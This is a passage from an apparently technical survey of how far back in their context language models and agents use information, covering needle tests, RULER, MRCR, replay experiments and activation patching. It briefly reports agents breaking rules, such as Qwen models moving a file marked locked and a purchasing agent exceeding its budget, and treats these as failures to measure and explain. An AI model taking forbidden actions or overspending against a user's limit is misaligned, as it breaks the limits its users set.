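In the simplest version, the researcher inserts one sentence (the "needle") into a long irrelevant text (the "haystack") and puts a question about it at the end. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, used sentences that assign a "special magic number" to a word, and hid them among essays by the programmer Paul Graham. The researcher repeats the test at different lengths and depths and plots accuracy as a grid, with length on one axis and depth on the other. Depth is the share of the text that comes before the needle. With a text of L tokens and a needle at depth δ, the distance from the needle to the question is

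$$d=(1-\delta)\,L$$

If a sentence d tokens back contains a random seven-digit number, a model can't guess the number or know it from training, so a right answer shows that its output depends on that sentence. Questions about real facts need an extra control, in which the model answers without the text. As Hsieh and colleagues added irrelevant paragraphs to such questions, Yi-34B's accuracy fell towards its score with no text, and some of its answers matched the ones it gave without the text.

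Accuracy doesn't always fall steadily with distance. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that models use facts at the beginning and end of a text better than facts in the middle. According to *Context Is What You Need* (Paulsen, 2025), accuracy in older models was 76% when the relevant information came first, but moving it further in could lower accuracy below what the models scored without the text. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports the same U-shaped pattern on texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev (a model restricted to a set of allowed answers).

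If the pattern also holds for much longer contexts, the purchasing agent at step 500 should be relatively good at using the budget from step 1, even though it is the furthest back, and worst at using a correction the user sent at step 250. An influence curve that declines steadily with distance would underestimate the budget's influence and overestimate the correction's.

### Reading off an effective length

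RULER combines 13 tasks. Some are needle tests, and others require the model to trace a chain of variables, find the most common words in a list or answer a question from one relevant paragraph among many. Hsieh and colleagues ran 17 models on 500 examples of each task at each length from 4K to 128K tokens. They defined a model's effective length as the longest at which its average score exceeded 85.6%, the score of an older model, Llama 2 7B, at 4K. All 17 models had claimed context windows of at least 32K, but only about half exceeded that threshold at 32K.

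The 85.6% pass mark is arbitrary and strongly affects the result. The table applies four pass marks to the published scores.

| Model | 95% | 90% | 85.6% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16K | 32K | 64K | 64K |
| GLM4 9B | below 4K | 16K | 64K | at least 128K |
| LWM 7B | below 4K | below 4K | below 4K | 4K |

The first three models have the same effective length at the official pass mark. With a mark of 95%, GLM4 fails even on the shortest texts, but with a mark of 80% it does better than Llama. GPT-4's effective length ranges from 16K to its full 128K window, depending on the mark. A figure for usable context therefore means little without a task and a pass mark, which makes it hard to interpret the claim on CodingFleet, a software vendor's blog, that models reliably use 50–65% of their advertised context.

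A fixed mark also combines the effect of length with a model's general ability. LWM scored 82% at 4K and 65% at 128K, while Llama 3.1 70B fell from 97% to 67%. LWM lost less and scored almost as well at 128K, but its effective length is below 4K and Llama's is 64K. Setting the mark at 90% of each model's score at 4K would raise LWM's effective length to 8K and leave the other three at 64K.

A small difference in score near the threshold can change a model's effective length. A version of Llama 3 from the company Gradient scored 85.4% at 32K tokens, 0.2 points below the threshold, so its official effective length is 16K. The sampling error from 6,500 examples is about 0.4 points, which is larger than the shortfall.

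RULER doesn't vary depth systematically, so its averages can hide a weak spot in the middle of the text. *Needle Threading* (2024) avoids this by plotting accuracy against length and depth and drawing a contour where accuracy crosses the pass mark. For a single needle, it takes the shortest length on that contour as the model's effective length, so the model has to pass at every depth. It found that most models' effective lengths were far below their advertised limits.

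### Harder tests

Leading models now do so well on RULER that it barely separates them, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026). Even in 2024, most of the models tested scored almost perfectly on the simplest needle test. One reason may be that the question repeats words from the needle, so the model can find it by matching text. In NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark, the question and the needle share few words, so the model must infer the connection. In the purchasing example, the needle might be "The grant won't stretch beyond five thousand" and the question "Could the lab buy a $6,000 microscope?"

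Other tests require the model to connect several facts. In RULER's variable-tracking task, one line sets X1 to 12345, a later line sets X2 equal to X1, another sets X3 equal to X2, and the model has to list every variable with that value. Yi-34B became less accurate as Hsieh and colleagues lengthened the chain or added more chains.

A third way to make the task harder is to use filler that resembles the needle. When all the filler was other needles, Yi-34B's accuracy at 256K dropped by about 40 points. It often returned a number located near the correct one in the text, which suggests that it had found the approximate place but not the exact line.

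*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on texts of 128K tokens or more. Several did well on the basic tasks, but all of them became much less accurate as the tasks got harder. Passing an easy task at 128K therefore doesn't establish that a model's effective length is 128K in general.

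Some tests require the model to notice what is missing. Willison's *AbsenceBench* describes a benchmark in which the model sees a text and a copy with parts removed, and has to identify those parts. The highest average score Willison lists is 71%, for a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. The same model scored only 31% on changes to software. An agent faces a similar problem when it has to notice that nobody approved a purchase.

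Harder tasks also bring new measurement errors. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) had models count records scattered through texts of up to 100K tokens. When the longest text contained one record, Qwen3-32B was right in 22 of 30 attempts if it answered immediately and 14 of 30 if it reasoned first. But in 12 of the 16 failures with reasoning, the model reached its output limit of 4,096 tokens before it could answer. Among the attempts that finished, reasoning was slightly more accurate than answering immediately.

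The same experiment produced a curve with no clear effective length. When counting 20 records, a Gemma model was right in none of 30 attempts at 5K tokens, 21 of 30 at 8K and none at 15K. The researchers couldn't explain the peak. Anyone who tested only 8K and 15K would have reported a limit between them and missed the failure at 5K.

### Scores in 2026

Many comparisons of recent models use MRCR, in which a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, called needles, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one, such as the third. The table gives scores on the second version of MRCR with eight needles. The scores come from secondary sources: *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a post on a personal site; CodingFleet; and AnotherWrapper's leaderboard, *OpenAI MRCR v2 8-needle (256K-512K)* (2026).

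| Model | Score | Input tokens | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 1M | 15 March 2026 | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% | 512K–1M | 15 March 2026 | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.5% | 1M | 15 March 2026 | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% | 512K–1M | by June 2026 | CodingFleet |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% | 512K–1M | by June 2026 | CodingFleet |
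| Muse Spark 1.3 | 98.5% | 256K–512K | 2 September 2026 | AnotherWrapper |

OpenAI's score doubled from one version to the next, while Anthropic's fell by more than half, so a model's score is hard to predict from its predecessor's. It is also hard to predict from the model's general ability. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) gives MRCR scores, as of 10 August 2026, of 91.5% for OpenAI's Sol and 41.3% for the cheaper Luna, although Luna nearly matches Sol on most other tests.

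Scores on more realistic tasks are much lower. GDP.pdf, from the company Surge AI, tests reasoning over documents totalling 4,592 pages, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026). On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a best score of 33%, by Meta's Muse Wonder Full. In *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), agents have to follow instructions in a long context. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in July, 36.2%.

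These low scores don't show that the models lose track of distant text. In HANDBOOK.md, an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion, so an agent that met each of ten independent criteria 90% of the time would pass about 35% of its attempts. Estimating the effect of length also requires comparing results on the same task at several lengths, and neither score comes from such a comparison.

Scores are also harder to compare when the test versions or the companies running the model differ. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) found that developers had used different versions of the needle test and MRCR, so their published scores weren't comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (9 November 2026) compares companies that run the same open models. Of 103 such services, 24 scored significantly below a reference copy of the model on a set of tests that includes one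 with about 100K input tokens.

That long-context test was the noisiest of the three in the index. Its average 95% interval narrowed from ±4.7 points to ±2.6 when the number of runs per question rose from 10 to 25. The extra runs alone should have narrowed it only to about ±3.0, so the corrected answer keys and the new grading model may also have helped.

### When finding the fact is not enough

A model can fail a long-context question because it didn't find the evidence, or because it found the evidence but didn't use it properly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate these two causes. They inserted filler between the evidence and the question in short arithmetic, general knowledge and programming problems. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted only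 a word-for-word copy as a success.

Given a 30,000-token prompt of filler essays and problem text, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems exactly, about as many as without the filler, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24 points. On a simple task of adding three numbers from a list, accuracy fell by 59 points within the first 7,000 tokens, while recitation fell by only 8 points.

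A model that can recite the evidence when asked may not have retrieved it while solving the problem. An example from the paper is more convincing because the model recites the evidence and attempts the problem in the same answer. After 25,000 spaces, it correctly wrote that x1 = 100, so x2 = 100, and that x3 = x2 + 46. It then wrote that it couldn't work out x3 because it didn't have the value of x2.

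Du and colleagues also masked the filler, so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. This removed any effect of the filler's content but kept the gap in position between the evidence and the question. The table gives accuracy with no gap and with a gap of 30,000 masked tokens.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 97% → 47% | 66% → 32% |
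| School mathematics | 86% → 67% | 65% → 49% |
| General knowledge | 63% → 42% | 54% → 42% |
| Programming | 57% → 7% | 35% → 27% |

These losses must come from the positions, which training may not have prepared the models for. Moving the evidence next to the question, after thousands of spaces, kept the distance between them constant but didn't eliminate the drop in accuracy, which still reached 20 points in Llama and 17 in Mistral.

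Both models are small and date from 2024. With 30,000 spaces as filler, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added the three numbers perfectly. On the other tasks they lost between 1 and 7 points, though Gemini improved by 6 on school mathematics. Du and colleagues didn't test recitation in these models, so the evidence that length hurts performance despite perfect retrieval comes from the two small ones. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) found that 18 models got worse as the input grew longer, even on deliberately simple tasks, which suggests that the decline itself is more general. The researchers' employer, Chroma, is a retrieval company and benefits if long contexts work badly.

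One remedy is to have the model copy out the relevant evidence and then solve the problem from that copy, without the long text. The answer then depends on the distant evidence through the copy rather than directly. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, the method raised Mistral's score on school mathematics from 36% to 67%. GPT-4o gained at most about 4 points on two RULER tasks.

### Irrelevant text before every step

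Agents often receive extra text at each step, such as search results or notes from a memory system. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested how this text affects a task that is easy at every step. Qwen3-8B processed 400 records, one per message. For each record, it had to write how many it had processed so far, copy a code, add two numbers and say whether the code had appeared before. The model's answers, including the wrong ones, stayed in its context.

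Without extra text, the counter was right in all 8,000 steps across 20 runs. With a block of irrelevant prose and fake codes before each step, it failed in all 20 runs. On one of the two machines Serval used, 63% of the lines had a wrong count. Errors in copying codes and adding numbers stayed below 1% of steps. Measuring only overall task success would not have shown this difference.

The number the model needed was in its own previous answer, so the failure didn't involve distant information. The block added only about 800 tokens to a context of about 6,000, and Serval removed it from the history after each step. Relevant text also caused the failure. A list of the codes already seen helped the model recognise repeats but broke the counter in every run.

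In another experiment, Serval changed the count in one of the model's past answers, around step 100, to 10 more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the model's count was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later, even though about 100 earlier answers contained correct counts. For each new count, the model seems to have relied mainly on its latest answer, but the change affected later counts indirectly for at least 20 steps, because each wrong count led to the next.

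Serval then combined the irrelevant blocks with a reminder of the correct count, placed just before each message. Over 200 steps, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs without the reminder and in none with it. It failed in 19 runs when neutral text of the same length was used instead. When a single reminder was given after the first error, 5 of the 15 runs that received it never recovered and others relapsed.

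The experiment tested one small model, which answered without reasoning first, on an artificial task in French. The reminders came from a program that always had the correct count. For the purchasing agent, the equivalent would be software that adds up the agent's orders and inserts "$4,700 spent" before each decision. The experiment gives some reason to prefer this to relying on the agent's own running total, but it doesn't show how often the reminder is needed.

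### What a score implies about reach

If a model reports a random number from 200,000 tokens back, its reach for that question is at least 200,000 tokens. Afendulev and colleagues' experiment with hybrid models showed that this result doesn't extend to behaviour that isn't prompted by a question.

A wrong answer doesn't mean that distant text had no effect. Suppose the agent states its budget correctly after 20,000 tokens of price lists but incorrectly after 200,000. If the answer would have been correct with different price lists of the same length, it depends on the original lists, some of which may be 150,000 tokens back. The model then has a long reach despite its short effective length on the needle test.

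To check this, a researcher can keep the length and the needle's position fixed and replace only the filler. If the answer changes by more than the noise floor, the model's output depends on the filler's content. If accuracy is equally low with every kind of filler and with the filler masked, the positions are the more likely cause.

### Claims of very short windows

Paulsen makes the most extreme claims, reporting that a few leading models failed with as little as 100 tokens of context and that most got much worse by 1,000 tokens. The test covered 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models read lines such as "Abigail Holmes has 19 red balloons", in random order, and answered four kinds of question. They had to look up one person's number, add up the numbers for one kind of object or colour, add up all the numbers, or list the matching numbers in order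 of the owners' names.

In three of the four tasks, a longer text also means more work. At roughly 10 tokens per line, a text of 1,000 tokens contains about 100 numbers to add. A model that got each addition right 99.5% of the time would reach the correct total in only 61% of attempts, even if it read every line perfectly. Paulsen was surprised that adding all the numbers was harder than selecting some and adding those, and took this as further evidence that large contexts are ineffective. But selecting leaves far fewer numbers to add, which could explain the result without any effect of context length.

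Models did much better on the single lookup, the only one of the four tasks where the work doesn't grow with the text. Even there, no model stayed accurate up to its full context window. Paulsen doesn't set a fixed pass mark, so the resulting lengths are hard to compare with RULER's. The rankings also changed with the task. OpenAI's o4-mini was among the best at adding up selected numbers but among the worst at looking up a single one.

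The later MRCR scores rule out a general limit of 1,000 tokens, since GPT-5.5 answered correctly about three-quarters of the time with more than 500 times as much text. Paulsen's results are better evidence that models make mistakes when they do long calculations without tools. The purchasing agent could therefore start to fail at very different context lengths when recalling its budget and when adding up its spending.

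## Replaying conversations and agent runs with one step changed

Most of the tests so far change part of a text and keep the rest fixed, so they miss relayed effects, which pass through what the agent writes and does along the way. If the user's budget had been $50,000 instead of $5,000, the purchasing agent would probably have bought different equipment and taken different notes, so its log at step 500 would look quite different. To include these effects, a researcher has to do a replay, which means going back to an earlier step, changing it and letting the agent continue from there.

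### Direct and relayed effects

Suppose the agent restates its goal in a note at step 480 that reads "$5,000 budget, $300 left." A researcher then changes the budget in the user's message at step 1 to $50,000. If they hold steps 2 to 499 fixed, including the note, any change in the choice of lens is the direct effect of the message. If they let the agent regenerate those steps, the note will probably change too, and any change in the choice of lens is the total effect. The relayed effect is the total effect minus the direct effect. With invented figures, if the probability of ordering the $600 lens rises by 12 percentage points when only the message changes and by 80 points when the agent regenerates the later steps, the relayed effect is 68 points.

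Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, separate the two effects experimentally. Their agent tidies a small file system and must never move a locked file. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start, and had Qwen3-8B reason about each version before acting. The model moved the file in 45 of 114 pairs when it was unlocked, and never when it was locked. They then gave each history the reasoning written for the other version. With the reasoning held fixed, changing the history altered whether the agent moved the file in at most two pairs. Nearly all of the effect of the file being locked therefore passed through the reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model, gave almost the same result.

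In that experiment the model wrote the reasoning immediately before acting, but relays can also run through several steps. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) describes a search agent that had to name the party of Hawaii's sixth governor. Its first search returned a passage that named Linda Lingle but not her party. The agent used her name in its next query, which found her party. Changing the first passage while holding the later text fixed would probably have had little effect, because the later text contains the party. But without the first passage, the agent might never have searched for Lingle.

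A relay can also pass on outdated information. In another test, Mouseli and Moayedi locked a file after the agent had correctly noted that it was unlocked. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, it moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases with its notes in the context and in 10 of 75 without them. Qwen3.5-9B showed no such increase. Similarly, if the user lowered the purchasing agent's budget at step 490, the agent could keep using the old figure from its note at step 480.

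### How a replay works

The researcher first restores the agent's exact context just before the chosen step, along with the state of everything outside it, such as orders, files and web pages. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) do this in a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds and correct stock levels. Before changing anything, their software repeats every recorded action and checks that every result matches the original byte for byte. Live systems rarely allow this. Replaying the purchasing agent on a supplier's real website could order a second microscope, so the researcher would need a simulated supplier.

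*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents an open-source tool that offers five ways to change a step. The researcher can resample the agent's action from the same model, force a particular action, replace the result that a tool returned, edit the history, or use a different model from that step onwards. Resampling works only for text that the model generated. The model didn't generate the user's budget, so the researcher has to replace it with a different one.

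The researcher then either keeps the later steps fixed or lets the agent regenerate them, depending on which effect they want to measure, and repeats the replay many times.

### Why deletion is a poor test

Deleting a step instead of replacing it can leave a log that would never occur in practice, such as one with a tool result that the agent never requested. The agent may then respond to the broken log rather than to the missing information. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, rejects deletion for this reason and resamples steps instead. Like truncation, deletion also shifts the positions of the remaining tokens.

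An agent may also have a second copy of the deleted information. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that chooses from a list of possible actions on live websites. Disrupting the model's activations for this list, which is similar to deleting it, changed the agent's choice only if the list was its only source for that choice. In about half of the steps where the agent had made a valid choice, it had used the same value earlier and could recover it from the record of its own actions. Deleting the budget from step 1 of the purchasing agent's run might likewise have no effect if the note at step 480 repeats it.

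Deletion is more reasonable when the shorter context could have occurred naturally, as when a search agent receives one fewer result. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues deleted one search result at a time from lists of up to ten, then let the agent continue. Across 23,322 deletions, the median effects on the final answer, the quality of the next query and the number of turns were all zero. On average, deleting a result improved the final answer very slightly, perhaps because some results were distracting.

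Replacing a step in a failed run with a correction can show that the run was recoverable at that step, but not that the original step caused the failure, because a correction can supply the missing answer. In Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues' *CausalFlow* (2026), a language model writes three corrected versions of each step, and the method counts a step as responsible if any of the three leads to success. On three of the four benchmarks, the researchers also had a model predict the outcome instead of rerunning the later steps. Canale and Soulis make it harder for a correction to supply the answer by allowing only one replacement action and removing its free-text explanations.

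### A four-step example

Resampling a step and letting the agent continue can make an irrelevant step look decisive. Mahale demonstrates this with an artificial run of four steps, each of which comes out as 0 or 1:

- A is a coin flip that affects nothing.
- B is a coin flip that represents retrieving a piece of information.
- C is another coin flip that affects nothing.
- D is a tool call that copies B with probability 0.9 and does the opposite otherwise.

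The final score is half of B plus half of D. In the run under study, A was 0 and the other steps were 1, so the score was 1.

Suppose a researcher resamples A and lets every later step draw new random numbers. B now comes out as 1 only half of the time, so the average score falls to 0.5 and A appears to have an effect of −0.50. But A has no influence on the score, which fell only because the replay also redrew B. Resampling B, the decisive step, also gives −0.50. Mahale proves that A and B get the same estimated effect for every possible original run of this chain, so no threshold can separate them.

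The researcher can instead reuse the random numbers from the original run for all later steps. When they resample A this way, B, C and D come out as before, so the effect is 0. When they resample B, B is 0 half the time and D copies it, so the average score is 0.5 and the effect is −0.50.

| Step | Total effect, fresh randomness | Total effect, same randomness | Direct effect | Relayed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
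| A (irrelevant) | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (retrieval) | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| C (irrelevant) | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D (tool call) | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

To get the direct effect of B, the researcher holds D at 1 while resampling B. The score is then 1 or 0.5, which averages 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25. The relayed effect is the remaining −0.25.

The column for fresh randomness is especially misleading for measuring reach, because the replay redraws more of the run when the changed step is earlier. If a researcher plotted these effects against distance, the oldest steps could appear to matter most even if the agent had ignored them.

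Shah recognised this problem and proposed looking for the point of commitment, the latest step at which resampling still changes the outcome by more than chance. In 60 simulated runs of the four-step chain, Mahale found that this rule always chose D, but when randomness was reused, B had the largest effect in 52 of the runs. B is usually more relevant for measuring reach because it supplied the information that D acted on.

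The direct effect also has a weakness, because changing B to 0 while holding D at 1 creates a combination that the agent would produce only 10% of the time. The purchasing log has the same problem if the user's message says $50,000 and a later note says "$5,000 budget". The agent might ask the user which figure is right, and the researcher would count this response to the contradiction as a direct effect of the budget.

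### Why a zero does not prove irrelevance

In about one run in ten, D does the opposite of B, so one of them is 1, the other is 0, and the final score is 0.5 whatever B is. Resampling B with the same randomness gives an effect of exactly zero in these runs, because the relayed effect cancels B's direct effect, which is 0.25 in size. Repeating the replay more often doesn't help. The effects cancel exactly only because B and D have equal weight in the score, but partial cancellation would still make an important step look minor.

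Something similar could happen in the purchasing agent if a larger budget made it more willing to buy the expensive lens but also led it to write a note asking for approval first. For such cases, Mahale warns against reporting the relayed effect as a share of the total. In one variant of the chain, the direct effect is −0.10 and the relayed effect is +0.40, so the total is +0.30 and the relayed "share" is 133%. Reporting both effects with their signs is clearer.

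Resampling also shows zero effect when the model produces the same step every time. If the agent always writes "$300 left", resampling the note changes nothing, however much the agent relies on it. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how often resampling changed the step. If it never did, the researcher has to substitute a different note.

A step can also show zero effect because another step repeats its information. If the agent buys the cheaper lens whenever either the user's message or its own note gives the $5,000 limit, changing only one of them has no effect. Shah's tool can estimate Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over many combinations of other steps, some held at their original values and some resampled. In a simulated run that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong, the method gave those steps responsibility scores of 0.44 and 0.45 and a third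 step almost none. The scores summed to 0.909, close to the correct total of 0.91. Shah validated the method only on simulated chains like this one, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps. For a 500-step log, it is more practical to change the budget together with every note that repeats it.

### The unedited-replay control

Reusing randomness is difficult with a real language model. The software can store the random number behind each token and use it again, but once the context has changed, the same number may pick a different token. Mahale compared simulated next-token distributions with a total variation of 0.18. The best possible method picked the same token 82% of the time. If every token's probabilities differed by this much, two runs using that method would agree on ten tokens in a row only about 14% of the time. Reusing the random number did worse,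 with agreement between 0.4% and 63% depending on vocabulary size and the shape of the distribution. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) matches the random draws in pairs of agent replays to reduce noise. Researchers who use a commercial model usually can't reliably control these draws.

An easier solution is to replay the run without changing the step and compare the edited replays with these unedited ones. In the four-step chain, keeping A as it was and redrawing everything after it gives an average score of 0.5, the same as resampling A, so the difference is correctly zero. Keeping B at 1 and redrawing the rest gives 0.95, while resampling B gives 0.5, for an effect of −0.45. This comparison also avoids the chance cancellation in one run out of ten, because it averages over D's possible outcomes. But it measures B's average effect from that point on, not its effect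 in one particular run. The measured effect would also still be zero if a step's direct and relayed effects cancelled on average.

Canale and Soulis's benchmark tests whether a model can repair a failed run by replacing one action. For each repair, the agent continues five times from the new action and, as a control, five times from its own original action. The score is the difference in success rates. They excluded failures that the agent often recovered from on its own, which left 62 runs averaging 66 steps. The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51 points. When the researchers forced a strong model to make its correction at the last step, its score fell by 17 points. Many failures therefore apparently depended on something the agent had done earlier.

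Researchers need the control even at a temperature of zero. Mouseli and Moayedi reran one of their experiments with identical prompts. When the model acted without reasoning, it gave the same command as before in at least 147 of 150 cases. When it reasoned first, it gave the same command in only 96 to 117 of 150, depending on the condition, so 22–36% of its commands changed without any edit.

### Replacing a model's earlier replies

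*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest replay experiment on conversations. The experiment tested five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. The 627 tasks involved calling functions, writing code, describing data, querying databases, solving mathematics problems and summarising documents. Each model received every task both as one complete instruction and in pieces over several turns. On a scale from 0 to 1, all five models scored 0.14 to 0.22 lower when they received the tasks in pieces.

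Li and colleagues tested whether the models' own earlier replies contributed to this. They replaced each of those replies with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model generate its final reply again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, but the effect varied widely by task and model. Scores rose by 0.22 on function calls and fell by 0.13 on code, where the earlier replies presumably contained useful work. DeepSeek's average score fell by 0.15, while the other four models improved.

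The replacement also made the histories much shorter, so Li and colleagues ran a version that repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. On 264 conversations, the short replacements raised the score by 0.069 and the length-matched ones by 0.068. The improvement therefore came from removing the replies' content rather than from shortening the history, although the token counts still differed.

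Next they replaced one of the model's replies at a time. The model then regenerated all its later replies, but the user's messages stayed as recorded, so the test leaves out how a user might have reacted to the new replies. They selected 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse when given the instruction in pieces than when given it whole, and tested 1,440 replacements. In 64% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the final score. On average, 32% of the replacements in a conversation improved the score, 58% made no difference and 11% lowered it.

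Li and colleagues chose these conversations because they had failed, which makes improvement more likely. On tasks with only right and wrong answers, every selected conversation had scored zero, so a replay could not make it worse. In their earlier experiment, replacing all the previous replies corrected 51% of the conversations that had failed but caused 15% of those that had succeeded to fail, and a sample of only failures would miss that second effect.

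The 64% is also inflated because each conversation had about six chances to improve. If regenerating the later replies improved a failed conversation 10% of the time by luck alone, about 47% of conversations would improve at least once in six attempts.

The unedited-replay control is therefore the most informative part of the study. For 40 Qwen3-14B conversations, Li and colleagues compared each replacement with a replay that kept the original reply and regenerated everything after it. The replacements scored 0.085 higher on average (95% interval 0.027 to 0.154). Of the 219 replacements, 57 did better than the unedited replay, 35 did worse and 127 scored the same. The average gain over the original scores, across the 237 conversations, was 0.148. Some of that larger gain probably came from giving the model another try, although the two samples differ.

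Individual effects were only moderately repeatable. Li and colleagues took the replacement with the largest effect from each of 60 conversations and ran it twice more at a temperature of zero. In 43 cases, all three runs agreed on whether the score rose, fell or stayed the same. Picking the largest effects favours those that were large partly by chance, so a typical replacement may be more repeatable.

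The effect of replacing a reply had almost no correlation with the number of turns between that reply and the final request (rank correlation ρ = −0.005, on a scale from −1 to 1). Early replies may therefore matter as much as late ones, but the result doesn't establish this, for three reasons. The correlation uses signed effects, so gains and losses could both shrink with distance and still leave it near zero. Replacing an early reply also regenerates more of the conversation, which gives a failed run more chances to recover and could hide a real decline in influence with distance. Finally, the conversations were short, so the result doesn't cover replies hundreds of steps back.

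### Tracing a fact through an agent's history

Replays show whether a step affects an action but not which parts of the text carry the effect inside the model. Mouseli and Moayedi investigated this with activation patching. They took two versions of an agent's history, identical except that a file was locked in one and unlocked in the other. They ran the model on the unlocked version, but at one layer and one group of positions they substituted the activations from the locked version. The recovered fraction measures how far this moves the output towards that of the locked version:

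$$R=\frac{x_{\text{patched}}-x_{\text{unlocked}}}{x_{\text{locked}}-x_{\text{unlocked}}}$$

Here x is the log-probability of the command to move the file. A recovered fraction of 1 means the patched activations are enough to produce the whole effect, and 0 means they produce none of it. For comparison, the researchers also asked the model whether the file was locked and measured its answer. In the table, the recovered fractions are largest in the middle layers.

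| Model | History → action | History → answer | Question → answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.75 |

"History" excludes the word that states whether the file is locked. The model had therefore spread this fact to its activations for other text, and the action depended on those activations. Part of the effect came from later mentions of the file's name, although none of them said whether it was locked. These mentions had more influence than an equal number of mentions of other files. By contrast, the answer to the question depended mainly on activations at the question. This is further evidence that asking an agent about a fact doesn't test how the agent uses it.

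The direct effect includes this spread through the tokens in between, as in Xiang's experiment on ordinary text. Information in an agent's context can therefore pass through intermediate activations even if the agent never writes it down again.

An action may depend on a fact that is out of date. Mouseli and Moayedi also patched histories in which a later event had reversed the lock, choosing cases where the model still acted on the original value. The history again accounted for most of the effect on the action, with recovered fractions of 0.81 and 0.86. Strong dependence on earlier context therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is using it correctly.

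The experiment covered only actions without reasoning, in two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. The histories were also very short, with a median of about 114 tokens outside the critical word for Qwen3-8B in a related test. Patching needs two versions that match almost token for token, which is hard to arrange in a realistic run. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create such pairs by removing the agent's chosen action from its list of options, but after a single step the two runs were too different to compare.

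A patch that has no effect is also hard to interpret. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examined activations from which a classifier could predict how decided an agent was about its next action. Adding a direction associated with a particular action made the agent choose that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Changing the written reasoning had strong effects. The activations may still have mattered, and the edit may have failed because it targeted the wrong direction or too small a part of the network.

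### A design for the purchasing agent

Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes nearly 400 decisions per version. Regenerating the whole log from step 1 for each decision would take about 200,000 steps per version. Holding the log fixed takes only about 400 steps, but it leaves out the relayed effect.

A compromise that takes less compute is to edit the relays by hand. The researcher finds every note that repeats the budget or depends on it, then compares the original log with three edited versions, in which only the user's message, only the notes, or both are changed. Changing only the message measures its direct effect, and changing only the notes shows how much the agent relies on them. Changing both avoids a contradiction between $50,000 in the message and $5,000 in the notes. It also detects dependence on the budget when either copy alone would be enough to keep the agent's behaviour the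 same. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) proposes a labelling scheme that could help to find the notes, because it separates the steps where a reason for an action first appears from the later steps that carry it forward. The labels describe only the visible log, so the researcher still has to test whether those steps affect the action.

Each version should start from the same restored state, with repeated runs of the original log as the control. This design still misses effects that passed through the agent's earlier purchases. With $50,000 to spend, the agent might already have bought a better lens by step 300, and only a replay that regenerates the earlier steps would show this. A smaller number of full replays from step 1 would show whether such effects are large enough to matter.

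## How long a goal or instruction keeps acting

When a purchasing agent buys a $600 lens with only $300 of its budget left, the user can see that it has drifted but not why. If the budget is no longer in the agent's context, restoring it should help. If the budget is still there but a supplier's discount offer had more effect on the choice, repeating the budget may not be enough. The user can distinguish these cases by replaying the run with edited histories.

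### Four causes of drift

Drift has at least four possible causes, and several can act at once:

- Lost influence: the budget is still in the context but lies beyond the agent's reach, so changing it no longer changes what the agent buys.
- Competition: the budget still affects the choice, but later material, such as a discount offer or the agent's own record of overspending, affects it more.
- Removal: compaction or truncation has taken the budget out of the context.
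- Weak compliance: the agent never followed the budget reliably, and a long run only gave it more chances to fail.

An agent that follows an instruction unreliably can easily look as if it has forgotten it. If an agent has a 2% chance of breaking its spending limit on each purchase, it has an 87% chance of breaking it at least once in 100 purchases, even though it is no more likely to break it on the hundredth purchase than on the first.

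### A test that separates the causes

The researcher restores the run at several points, such as steps 20, 100, 250 and 500, and offers the agent the same two lenses each time. In every version the last message states that the agent has spent $4,700, because one of the versions removes the purchase history. To keep the example simple, the log contains no notes that repeat the budget. At each point the researcher compares the unedited log with three edited ones:

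- Changed budget: the user's message gives $50,000 instead of $5,000.
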